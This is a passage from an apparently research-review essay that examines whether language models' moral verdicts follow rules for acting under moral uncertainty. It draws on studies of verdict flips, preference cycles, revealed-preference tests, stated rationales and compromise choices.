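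A published flip rate has to be converted to get e, the rate at which a single verdict is wrong. If two wordings of each dilemma disagree 20 percent of the time, and their errors are independent and equally likely, then e is about 11 percent, since 2 × 0.11 × 0.89 is roughly 0.20.

Asking in five wordings and taking the majority verdict would reduce errors. If each wording independently gives the wrong verdict 20 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only 5.8 percent of the time, and the two rules would score about 94 and 68. But errors often aren't independent. If a model favors the first option, five wordings that list the options in the same order will all bias it toward that option.

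The calculation also assumes that every dilemma is equally likely to flip, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that flips cluster in cases where a model's verdict was already wavering. Those may well be the dilemmas on which aggregation rules disagree, since the rules can only disagree where moral theories do. Suppose that 60 of the 100 dilemmas never flip and the other 40, including all 30 on which the rules disagree, get each verdict half the time. The average error rate is still 20 percent, but both rules now score 80. Testing more wordings would reveal the problem but not fix it, because the model has no settled verdict on those 30 dilemmas for either rule to predict.

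## Whether moral choices fit one consistent set of preferences

A model can give the same verdict every time it is asked about a dilemma, yet its verdicts on different dilemmas can be inconsistent with each other. It might judge lying worse than stealing, stealing worse than breaking a promise, and breaking a promise worse than lying. Each verdict could be defensible on its own, but no ranking from best to worst can contain all three. This pattern is called a preference cycle, and preferences without cycles are called transitive. Only some aggregation rules can produce cycles, and researchers can look for cycles without knowing the right answers or the model's credences.

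### Which rules can produce a cycle

Suppose a model has equal credence in three theories that rank three actions differently.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | A | B | C |
| Theory 2 | B | C | A |
| Theory 3 | C | A | B |

Each theory is consistent, but majority voting among the theories produces a cycle, as it did for the manager with three job candidates. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

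The expected-choiceworthiness rule can't produce a cycle of pairwise choices as long as the credences and the theories' values stay fixed, because it gives each action a single number. The favorite-theory rule can't either, if the favorite theory ranks every action. But when there are only two actions, as in MoralChoice, expected choiceworthiness with 0–1 normalization and the Borda count both pick the action favored by the theories that hold most of the credence, and these choices can form a cycle. A cycle is therefore no evidence against these two methods, unless the theories' scales are fixed across decisions.

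Noise can also produce cycles. A model that chooses at random within each pair will produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average. Asking about each pair many times helps distinguish noise from inconsistent preferences.

| Process | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C | Chooses C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random choice of theory by credence | 67% | 67% | 67% |
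| Noisy maximizing of expected choiceworthiness | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Favorite theory, if theory 1 is slightly ahead | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The third row assumes that each theory's best, middle and worst actions score 2, 1 and 0. All three actions then average 1, so the choice among them depends on noise.

Finding no cycles is weak evidence against voting. If three theories with equal credence ranked three actions at random, a majority vote would produce a cycle in only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6 percent. Cycles are even rarer with real theories, because they agree about many things. Cycles cannot occur if one theory has more than half of the credence.

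### Survey answers on a budget

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, adapted a test that economists use to check whether a shopper's purchases fit one set of preferences. In October 2024, he asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, that it is morally acceptable to:

1. withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm
2. let machines make morally significant decisions if they are more efficient
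3. use personal data without consent for significant benefits to society
4. accept some risk of harm to a few people to save many
5. restrict individual autonomy to improve overall welfare

The models first answered freely. In each of the next 160 rounds, they had to choose from a list of 100 ready-made sets of five answers. Every set used exactly 12 points. In a round that started from zero on every statement, for example, each step of agreement might use 2 points on the first statement and 1 point on the others, so a model could agree more with one statement only by agreeing less with another. Where a statement started at 5, steps toward disagreement used the points instead. Seror varied which statement took more points per step, and started from each of the 32 combinations of zeros and fives.

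The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference tests whether a model's choices are consistent. If the choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that the model prefers one set of answers to another, then no choice may show a strict preference for the second set over the first. Choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some fixed assignment of values could explain them all.

Two choices are enough to violate consistency. For example, a model might have a budget of 8 for answering two statements, and its ideal answer to both might be 5. In one round, each step on the first statement uses 2 units of the budget and each step on the second uses 1, and the model picks (3, 2) over (2, 4). Since (2, 4) is closer to its ideal than (2, 3), it must prefer (3, 2) to (2, 3). In another round, the rates are swapped, and the model picks (2, 3) over (4, 2). Since (4, 2) is closer to its ideal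 than (3, 2), it must also prefer (2, 3) to (3, 2).

Seror used an index to measure how badly each model violated the axiom. The index equals 1 when there are no violations and is lower the more the budgets must shrink to eliminate them. The best model scored only 0.417. He cautions that the scores probably understate the models' consistency, because a list could omit the answer a consistent model would have picked. Each list showed about a fifth of the 521 sets of answers that a budget allows.

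He therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated datasets of random picks from the same lists. A model passed at the 5 percent level if at most 5 percent of the random datasets scored at least as high. Seven of the 39 models (18 percent) passed. Two of these also passed at the 1 percent level, and nine models passed at the 10 percent level. The published table lists only 37 models. A Llama model with one billion parameters passed, while GPT-4o and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 failed.

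If every model had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5 percent level, so seven is probably more than luck. But five models scored no better than at least 96 percent of their random datasets. Seror concludes that at least one model from each major provider behaved as if it had approximately stable moral preferences. A safer conclusion is that a few models' choices weren't purely random, since even these models were far from satisfying the axiom.

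The task also differs from a moral decision because a model that can't give its real answers has to choose which opinions to misreport, rather than which of two actions to take. One Mistral model described its choice as "just a random selection".

### Fitted utilities for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found much more consistency with a simpler task. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes and asked which outcome the model would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and a devastating asteroid impact. They presented each pair in both orders, usually running each prompt ten times, and used an algorithm to pick informative pairs instead of testing all of them.

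They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a spread σ, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted utilities predicted choices better for larger models, and the share of triples with a cycle fell below 1 percent for the largest. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

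This is good evidence that larger models rank ordinary outcomes consistently, but it shows little about aggregation rules. Nearly every moral theory ranks a kayak above an asteroid impact, so a model that decided by a vote among theories would rarely produce a cycle on such a list. A test on dilemmas where theories conflict would be more informative.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models assign a gamble roughly the average value of its possible outcomes. This result concerns factual uncertainty, so a model could treat gambles this way and still follow its favorite theory on moral questions.

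Another issue is how to treat ties. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money over the car when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers reasonably interpret the "A" answers as indifference and average the results from the two orders, which gives a 50/50 preference.

*Utility Engineering* is best known for finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges this result by changing the answer format. The model's answers favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but the scores were much more uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. This weakens the claim that the model values lives unequally more than the claim that its preferences are consistent,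 since a model that values all lives equally has a consistent ranking with many ties.

### One noisy ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute the assumption that each model's choices come from a single ranking plus noise. They tested seven open models on four tasks with 50 items each. In one task, the models chose which of two Moral Machine characters should be sacrificed. In the others, they chose the funnier joke, the larger US city, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

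Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this condition more than a single ranking with identically distributed noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

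Chawla and colleagues present this as a problem for *Utility Engineering*, but that paper's method allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The formula then predicts that A is chosen over B 92 percent of the time, B over C 63 percent, and A over C only 74 percent. These choices break the condition even though they follow a single ranking. A cycle in which each choice is the more likely one, like GPT-OSS 20B's, would count against both kinds of model.

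They propose instead that a model draws each answer from one of several consistent rankings. They call this a "parliament of thoughts", but it is closer to picking a moral theory at random than to voting or bargaining. Mixtures of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to rarely used rankings.

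| Effective number of rankings | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 | 2.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The factual tasks serve as a control because their answers don't depend on moral theories. The models' choices required an average of 2.3 rankings for populations and 2.4 for half-lives, compared with 2.8 for the moral task, so most of the apparent plurality can't be due to competing moral theories. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 required more rankings for the moral task than for either factual one, which is consistent with moral uncertainty. Some of these estimates are less reliable because the fitting procedure had problems with Qwen 2.5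 on the moral task and Qwen 3.6 on half-lives.

### Rankings of moral violations

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested moral choices most directly. They gave five models pairs of short stories about seven kinds of moral violation, such as disloyalty and physical or emotional harm, and asked which was worse. Each model judged all the pairs at six levels of severity and in two orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer.

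Their three tests correspond closely to processes that could produce a model's choices.

| Test | Process that would pass | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the likelier choice in every pair | Noisy maximizing of expected choiceworthiness, or a noisy favorite theory | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking predicts every choice with at least 90% probability | The same, with little noise | 8 of 60 |
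| The probabilities fit a random draw from several rankings | Random choice of theory by credence | 13 of 60 |

Random choices on the 21 pairs in a set would produce a complete ranking only 0.24 percent of the time, so 36 of 60 is far above chance. But the ranking, or the pattern of violations, changed in 26 of 30 cases when the researchers reversed the order of the options. A position bias could even help a model pass. If the violations always appear in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first option produces a perfect ranking, and reversing the order reverses that ranking. In one of Grok's sets, reversing the order almost completely reversed the ranking.

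The low pass rate for random draws bears on MoralChoice, where a split verdict could mean that the model picks a theory at random each time. In 47 of the 60 sets, no mixture of rankings fits the probabilities, whatever credence each theory gets. Position bias could explain some of these failures, because it can distort the probabilities of a model that does pick theories at random.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the random-draw test. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Averaging over the two orders can be justified as a way to cancel position bias, but averaging over severity can combine rankings that really differ. Averaging only the two orders at each level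 of severity would show how much each kind of averaging contributes.

GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the five models. Its choices fit a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. It could be maximizing expected choiceworthiness, following a favorite theory, or taking votes in which one theory has most of the credence. It could also be using a rule with no moral content, such as always condemning the longer story, which would produce a perfect ranking too. The sets without a ranking are also ambiguous, because a cycle can come from voting or from noise. Probabilities near 100 percent throughout a cycle would suggest voting, while probabilities near 50 percent would suggest that the model has no firm preference among the options.

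## Whether the moral theory a model cites predicts its verdict

A model whose verdicts fit a single ranking could be following its favorite moral theory, or it could be condemning the longer story every time. The reasons it writes provide more evidence, but a model can write a plausible reason for a choice it made on some other basis. For example, a model that writes that five deaths are worse than one and then saves the five seems to be applying utilitarianism, though something else may have determined its choice.

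### Classifying the reasons in trolley problems

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) classified the reasons models gave in 640 dilemmas based on the Moral Machine. In one, the choice is between saving a boy and saving an elderly man. Each dilemma involves two groups of one to five people, sometimes equal in size. The paper's model lists have 71 entries, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, although a summary table gives the number as 85.

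After reading about 100 responses, the researchers listed 16 rationales. They classified eight as consequentialist, meaning based on an action's outcome. These include saving the most lives, saving the people with the longest left to live, and saving those who will contribute most to society. They classified the other eight as deontological, meaning based on duties, rights or rules. These include treating everyone as equals, choosing at random, obeying the law and protecting the vulnerable.

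Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled each response with one or more rationales in order of relevance, and the first counted most. One graduate student checked its labels on 64 responses, and a second checked eight of those. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrong labels and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.82. All the checked responses came from two models that had reasoned before deciding, so Gemini's accuracy on explanations written after a decision is unknown.

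The main measure is the consequentialist share of the rationales minus the deontological share. It runs from −1, when every rationale is deontological, to 1, when every rationale is consequentialist.

### Reasons before and after the decision

Samway and colleagues asked for the reasoning first in one set of prompts and the decision first in another.

| Average across models | Reasoning first | Decision first |
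|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist minus deontological share | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Same, dilemmas about age | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Same, dilemmas about gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Same, dilemmas about social status | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Same, dilemmas about fitness | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| How often the model saved the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Excluding responses that fit no category, about 53 percent of rationales were consequentialist when models reasoned before deciding, compared with about 62 percent when they explained the decision afterward. The average is slightly consequentialist in both cases, so the abstract's claim that reasoning before a decision tends to favor deontology is true only in comparison with the later explanations.

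These shares resemble credences in that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and researchers can get them from any model that explains its verdicts. The shares would equal the model's credences if it picked a theory at random in proportion to its credence, followed that theory, and reported it honestly.

But a model's credence in consequentialism shouldn't depend on whether it answers before or after giving its reasoning. If reasoning first did lower that credence, it should also make the model less inclined to save the larger group. The models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first, even though they cited consequentialism less.

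The comparison has two flaws. First, models wrote the section labeled "Scratchpad" first even when told to decide first, so Samway and colleagues renamed it "Reasoning" in the decision-first prompts, and some of the difference could come from the label. Second, the verdicts also differed between the two orders, and saving one doctor instead of five criminals needs a different justification from saving the five. Comparing only responses that reached the same verdict in the same dilemma would remove the second flaw, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

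They suggest that a model forced to decide before explaining itself relies on associations from its training, such as those between a group and its social value, and then constructs a consequentialist justification. Position bias probably contributes too, since a model that picks an option because it is labeled A has to invent any moral explanation it gives afterward. Models that changed their choice when the options were reordered also tended to save the larger group less often.

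### What the labels leave out

A more basic problem with the classification is that one theory can produce both kinds of rationale. Suppose a model is certain that every life counts equally and that saving more lives is better. When choosing between saving one person and saving five, it cites the number of lives, which is classified as consequentialist. When choosing between one man and one woman, it says their lives are equally valuable and picks at random, both of which are classified as deontological. If half of the dilemmas have equal groups, the model's overall score is 0, as if its credence were evenly divided between the two kinds of theory.

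This happened in at least one of the paper's examples. A model choosing between two criminals and two women explicitly took a utilitarian perspective, found no difference in the number of lives, and chose at random. The judge gave this reasoning only deontological labels. Conversely, the list counts rewarding people for their past contributions as consequentialist, although that looks more like a judgment about what they deserve. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some rationales could belong to either theory.

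The shares also depend on which considerations a prompt leads a model to mention. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that models giving moral advice relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Prompting the models to consider more values substantially reduced the difference. Such a prompt could change how often a model cites a theory without changing the model's credence in that theory.

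### Do the cited reasons predict the choice?

Some individual rationales did predict the verdict. Models that more often cited saving the most lives saved the larger group more often, as did models that more often cited treating everyone as equals. These correlations were generally stronger for reasons written before the decision. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that such reasoning is more faithful to how the model decides, though they note that it doesn't establish causation.

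However, the balance between the two theories in a model's reasons did not correlate strongly with how often it saved the larger group. So the theory a model mostly cites doesn't predict its verdicts well, although some particular reasons are informative. The most obvious of these, "save the most lives", nearly restates the decision. The correlations also compare whole models, so they don't show whether a model's reasons predict its choice in a particular dilemma. More capable models saved the larger group more often and may also write different reasons, so capability could explain some of the correlations.

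Unlike MoralChoice, the study compares models before and after preference training. This training made the rationales more deontological in three of the four pairs, but all four models became more likely to save the larger group. Of the six models trained to reason at length, five cited more consequentialist reasons than similar ordinary models that were told to think first, and all six saved the larger group more often. A shift in the cited theory therefore doesn't predict which way the verdict will move.

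Sometimes a model's reasons contradict its verdict. Choosing between five men and five homeless people, one model reasoned that saving the group with the higher social standing might be marginally better, but then saved the homeless people. The judge labeled this as choosing at random and saving the underprivileged. In another response, the model chose an elderly woman over an elderly man because society has tended to put women first, but the judge labeled its reasons as future contribution and dependents. The paper doesn't report how common either kind of mismatch is.

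### Replacing the reasoning

Changing a model's reasons is a more direct way to test whether they affect its verdicts. Chiu and colleagues (2025) did this as part of *MoReBench*, a test of how well models reason about 1,000 moral scenarios. They first recorded which of two actions a model chose after its own reasoning. They then replaced that reasoning with a human expert's argument for either the same action or the other one. They repeated this five times on 30 cases.

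| Verdicts that changed | Expert argued for the same action | Expert argued for the opposite action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 2.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.3% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.6% | 92.3% |

The paper's text names a Qwen model where the table has GPT-5-mini, so the identity of the second model is uncertain.

The effect is far too large to be noise, so the content of the reasoning can determine the action. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is likely faithful in these cases. But the experts had to clearly recommend an action, so a model could have ignored the moral argument and copied the recommendation. A better test would remove the recommendation and keep the argument, or keep the recommendation and replace a utilitarian argument with a Kantian one.

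The experiment also doesn't show where a model's own reasoning comes from. A model may lean toward an action before it starts writing and then write reasons that support that action. Replacing those reasons would still change the verdict, even though the model's initial lean had shaped them.

### What good reasoning leaves open

The main part of *MoReBench* scores the reasoning itself. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for the 1,000 scenarios. One criterion, for a scenario about a dangerous climb, is that the response weighs research success against a colleague's safety. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, with negative weights for things a good response should avoid. GPT-oss-120b judged whether responses met the criteria. The experiments used half of the scenarios, and the other half was kept private.

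Criteria about how moral considerations fit together matter most for aggregation rules, because a rule has to turn several considerations into one choice. The 14 reasoning models satisfied an average of 48 percent of these criteria in their reasoning and 65 percent in their final answers. Both averages were the lowest among the five categories of criteria. The paper's text gives 41.5 percent for the reasoning, but the figures in its table average 47.9. Many responses evidently list considerations without explaining how they lead to the verdict.

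A high score doesn't indicate which action the reasoning will support. To check the criteria, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. A fair test of reasoning should score them similarly, but this also means that two models could raise nearly all the same considerations and reach opposite verdicts.

One example resembles the compromises that philosophers discuss under moral uncertainty. A small Qwen model had to decide whether to distribute COVID tests for free or charge a small price to fund better ones. It considered what utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics would recommend, then proposed free tests for the poorest people and a small charge for everyone else. The model may have compromised as Susan does, because each theory might be right. It may also have chosen the best option on one theory, or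 have a habit of avoiding either-or questions. Its reasoning includes no credences that would help distinguish these explanations.

### Answers on behalf of a theory

Chiu and colleagues used a separate set of 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories. For each scenario, they gave models a definition of one theory and told them to reason and decide according to it. Experts wrote the scoring criteria from the perspective of the same theory.

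| Theory | Central idea | Score for reasoning | Score for final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Act on principles you could will everyone to follow | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Benthamite utilitarianism | Produce the greatest balance of good over bad | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | Follow principles no one could reasonably reject | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Act as a virtuous person would | 58.0 | 73.5 |
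| Gauthierian contractarianism | Follow rules that self-interested bargainers would accept | 56.7 | 68.8 |

A model can reason well within a moral theory on request without having any credence in it, just as a student can write an excellent essay on Kant without believing him. The higher scores for Kant and Bentham therefore don't by themselves show "partiality" toward their theories, as the abstract describes them.

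Answers like these could still provide one of the three measurements needed to test the rules, which is each theory's verdict on an action. For the voting rules and the favorite-theory rule, when there are two actions, this measurement would only have to show which action is better under each theory. Researchers would have to give the model the same dilemma once for each theory, but this dataset has a separate set of 30 scenarios for each theory.

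Because the scores combine criteria about the reasoning with criteria about the outcome, they don't show whether the answers are accurate enough. A model could score 75 and still recommend the wrong action. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) makes the related criticism that researchers mostly test which moral priorities models have and neglect whether models can work out what those priorities require in practice.

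A model's reading of Kant doesn't have to match an expert's to test a rule, though. If the model misunderstands Kant, its credence is presumably in its own version of the theory, so the rule should use that version. The misunderstanding has to be stable, and the question about credence has to concern the same version. A worse problem would be if the model's own preference influenced its answers about what each theory recommends, so that every theory appeared to recommend what the model already favors.

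Calculating expected choiceworthiness also requires a measure of how strongly each theory favors an action. Researchers could ask the model for a Kantian score from 0 to 100, but that would not show that the score is on the same scale as the utilitarian one.

### Weights that add up to 100

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had six models read short scenarios, list the morally relevant features, and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 100. The models then explained why the features mattered, reached an overall judgment, and named any missing information that would help. Members of the public did the same. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 other people compared pairs of responses without scoring them against a correct answer.

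In the first, on 12 scenarios from earlier studies, raters preferred the weights assigned by GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to those assigned by people. In the second, on 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, no model did significantly better than people, and Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse. Claude's estimated chance of winning a comparison on weighting fell from about 54 to 42 percent. The human answers had an advantage because the researchers selected the best human response to each scenario. Professional philosophers' answers did no better than those of the public.

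These weights resemble credences, but they attach to features of a scenario and can combine credence in a theory with the importance that theory gives a feature. Suppose a model gives a broken promise a weight of 60. It might have a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which the promise matters moderately, or a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which it matters six times as much. The two contribute equally to expected choiceworthiness. The favorite-theory rule might treat them very differently, because it ignores a theory with a credence of 0.1 unless every other theory has a lower one.

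One could still use the weights to help test whether reasons drive verdicts, by adding up the weights on each side of a decision and checking whether the model chose the heavier side. Kilov and colleagues didn't do this, and they say their experiments weren't designed to examine how the subtasks relate, but they published the models' responses, so others could try it. Agreement would be weak evidence, because each model wrote the weights and the verdict in the same response and could have made one fit the other. Asking for them in separate conversations would be more informative.

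### Imitation, and why prediction may be enough

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). They call one obstacle to measuring competence the facsimile problem. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains it, a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

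If a model has stable commitments, the values it endorses in general should help predict its judgments of particular cases. MINT summarizes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that tested this on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. General endorsements explained 1 to 10 percent of the variation in the models' judgments, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people. Both models are old, and people weren't especially consistent either, but the result is what one would expect from imitation.

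Haas and colleagues recommend using both tests that try to confirm a model's competence and adversarial tests that try to expose a lack of it. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) similarly checks whether a model identifies the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter. Asking for the decision before the reasons is a test of this kind, and on average the models in Samway and colleagues' study failed it.

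A skeptic could reply that none of this matters as long as the reasons predict the verdicts. If a model's stated reasons in one set of dilemmas reliably predicted its choices in another, a hospital considering the model for triage would learn something useful, even if the reasons played no part in those choices.

This seems right for forecasting familiar cases, but less so for unfamiliar ones, because a correlation that doesn't reflect how the model decides may disappear when circumstances change. This is partly why Haas and colleagues think evidence of competence is critical for predicting future behavior.

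Even if the cited theory predicts the verdict, this also doesn't show which aggregation rule the model followed. In the three-theory example from the first section, the expected-choiceworthiness rule picks B, although theory 1 has the most credence and ranks A first. A model that followed this rule and explained its choice would probably cite theory 2, the only theory that ranks B first. The cited theory would then predict the verdict, and a researcher who assumed it was also the theory with the most credence would wrongly conclude that the model had followed the favorite-theory rule.

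### What this means for the favorite-theory rule

Under the favorite-theory rule, a model with fixed credences would apply the same theory to every dilemma. In Samway and colleagues' study, every model gave more deontological reasons when the groups were equal in size and more consequentialist ones when they weren't. The difference was larger for more capable models. At face value, this is evidence that the models don't follow the rule.

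But a model certain of utilitarianism would show the same shift, because the classification treats its ties as deontological. A model whose credences depend on the situation, as Szabo and Modgil think they should, would show it too. And if the models generate reasons to fit their verdicts, the shift is weak evidence of which theory produced the reasons or the verdicts.

It is hard to tell from the verdicts which aggregation rule the model follows. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen 3 32B saved the larger group every time, while its rationales across all the dilemmas were split almost evenly between the two theories. It could be following only its favorite theory, utilitarianism. But many deontologists would also save five people instead of one if the car had to hit somebody, so expected choiceworthiness and voting would usually give the same verdict.

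Researchers could run a better test by asking a model what each theory recommends in a dilemma and then, in a new conversation, asking for its own verdict without mentioning any theory. Suppose the verdicts matched the utilitarian answer in 90 percent of the dilemmas where the theories disagreed. Utilitarianism might be the model's favorite theory, or the model might give it a credence of only 0.3 but side with it because it usually has the most at stake. To tell which, researchers would have to ask the model for its credences directly rather than infer them from its reasons or verdicts.

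## Compromise problems that separate adding from multiplying values

Most moral dilemmas come without numbers, so it's hard to say what a given rule would recommend. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) specified the numbers. They asked people and language models to choose for groups that wanted different things, in cases where adding the benefits favors one option and multiplying them favors another.

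Suppose two groups are of equal size. Option X is worth 10 to the first group and 1 to the second, and option Y is worth 5 to each. X has the larger sum, 11 to 10, but Y has the larger product, 25 to 10. Multiplying favors balanced options because one group's low value shrinks the product.

If the groups differ in size, each group's value u gets a weight b, the group's share of the population:

Weighted sum = Σ b · u, added over all groups

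Weighted product = Π uᵇ, multiplied over all groups

If the first group makes up 60 percent of the population, X has a weighted sum of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 and a weighted product of 10^0.6 × 1^0.4 = 3.98. Y scores 5 on both, so X still has the higher sum and Y the higher product. At 80 percent, X's product rises to 6.31 and X scores higher on both. The two formulas favor different options whenever the first group's share is between about 44 and 70 percent.

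The second formula is the Nash product, a standard solution to bargaining problems. Its values should be gains over a baseline, which is what each party would get without an agreement, and the choice of baseline can change the result. If both groups in the example start from −20 instead of 0, their gains are 30 and 21 under X and 25 and 25 under Y. X then has the larger product, 630 to 625, and it has the larger sum whatever the baseline.

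### What people chose

Participants had to advise a local health department on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives, and the question was which proposal was the "best compromise". One scenario looked like this:

| Saving per visit | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
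| Proposal one | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Moore and colleagues built one set of scenarios from the values 1, 51 and 101, and another from random values between 1 and 101. Adding the values led to a different proposal than multiplying them in 0.8 percent of the possible scenarios in the first set and 17 percent in the second. From each set, the researchers sampled 18 scenarios where the two formulas gave different results and 16 where they gave the same result, though five of the 16 from the first set involved ties.

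The participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of 3,239 applicants, 646 passed a test on reading the study's charts. The study had four groups of 102 participants. One group saw a bar chart whose areas represented the sums, one saw a 3D chart whose volumes represented the products, one saw both charts, and one saw neither.

When the formulas disagreed in the first set, 76 percent of answers matched the product if people saw the area chart, 67 percent if they saw the volume chart, 73 percent if they saw both and 54 percent if they saw neither. No more than 18 percent matched the sum in any of these groups. The charts don't seem to have pushed people toward the formula they illustrated, since support for the product was highest among people who saw only the area chart, which illustrated the sum.

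However, people may have been choosing equality rather than multiplying. With only the values 1, 51 and 101, the formulas strictly disagree only when one proposal gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third, and another gives everyone 51. Anyone who always picks equal shares will therefore make the same choice as the product formula in these cases. The random values are a better test because exact equality is rare, and Moore and colleagues report the same trend there.

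They also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality between groups. People favored the product's proposal whenever the two rules gave different results, but at two of the penalty sizes the results were always the same. The findings are therefore evidence against plain adding, but they can't distinguish multiplying from adding with a moderate inequality penalty.

In some of the 18 disagreements, the two leading proposals may have had equal sums. The smallest penalty removed at least ten of the disagreements, as we would expect if those were ties. Choosing the balanced proposal in a tie is compatible with adding.

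### What the models chose

Moore and colleagues gave the first set to five models that are now several generations old. In place of charts, some prompts described in words how to calculate the sum, the product or both. These are the results without any such description:

| | Product's proposal, formulas disagree | Sum's proposal, formulas disagree | Shared proposal, formulas agree |
|---|---|---|---|
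| People | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 0% | 40% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93% | 0% | 45% |
| Claude 2.1 | 94% | 0% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 1% | 30% |
| davinci-002 | 28% | 39% | 20% |

With three proposals, guessing would produce 33 percent in every column. GPT-4 almost always chose the proposal with the largest product when another had a larger sum, but only 40 percent of the time when the same proposal had both the largest product and the largest sum. A model that multiplied would choose it equally often in both cases. GPT-4 could usually find the largest product when asked for it directly, so a failure to calculate it doesn't explain the difference.

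A preference for equal shares might lead a model to reject a proposal that both formulas pick. If one proposal gives the groups 101, 101 and 51 and another gives each group 51, both formulas pick the first, but a model that favors equal shares would pick the second. GPT-4 also did better than chance on the agreement cases with random values, where exactly equal shares would rarely be available.

Without aids, GPT-4 and people chose the shared proposal at similar rates, 40 and 42 percent respectively. The "important misalignment" between models and people described in the abstract appears in the conditions with aids, where people chose the shared proposal 64 to 76 percent of the time and GPT-4 45 to 65 percent. But people saw charts while GPT-4 read descriptions of calculations, so these rates aren't directly comparable.

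The prompt favored balance by asking for the best compromise and telling the models that several parties might have to accept slightly less "to best balance the desires of the group". The models might have supported the sum more if the prompt had asked which proposal is right, or which they would choose.

### Compromise options and newer models

There seems to be no published rerun of this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest newer evidence is *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It adds two choices to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. One is a compromise that keeps something important from each side, and the other is a reframed option that changes the terms of the conflict. Fifteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and five people per dilemma chose among the four options.

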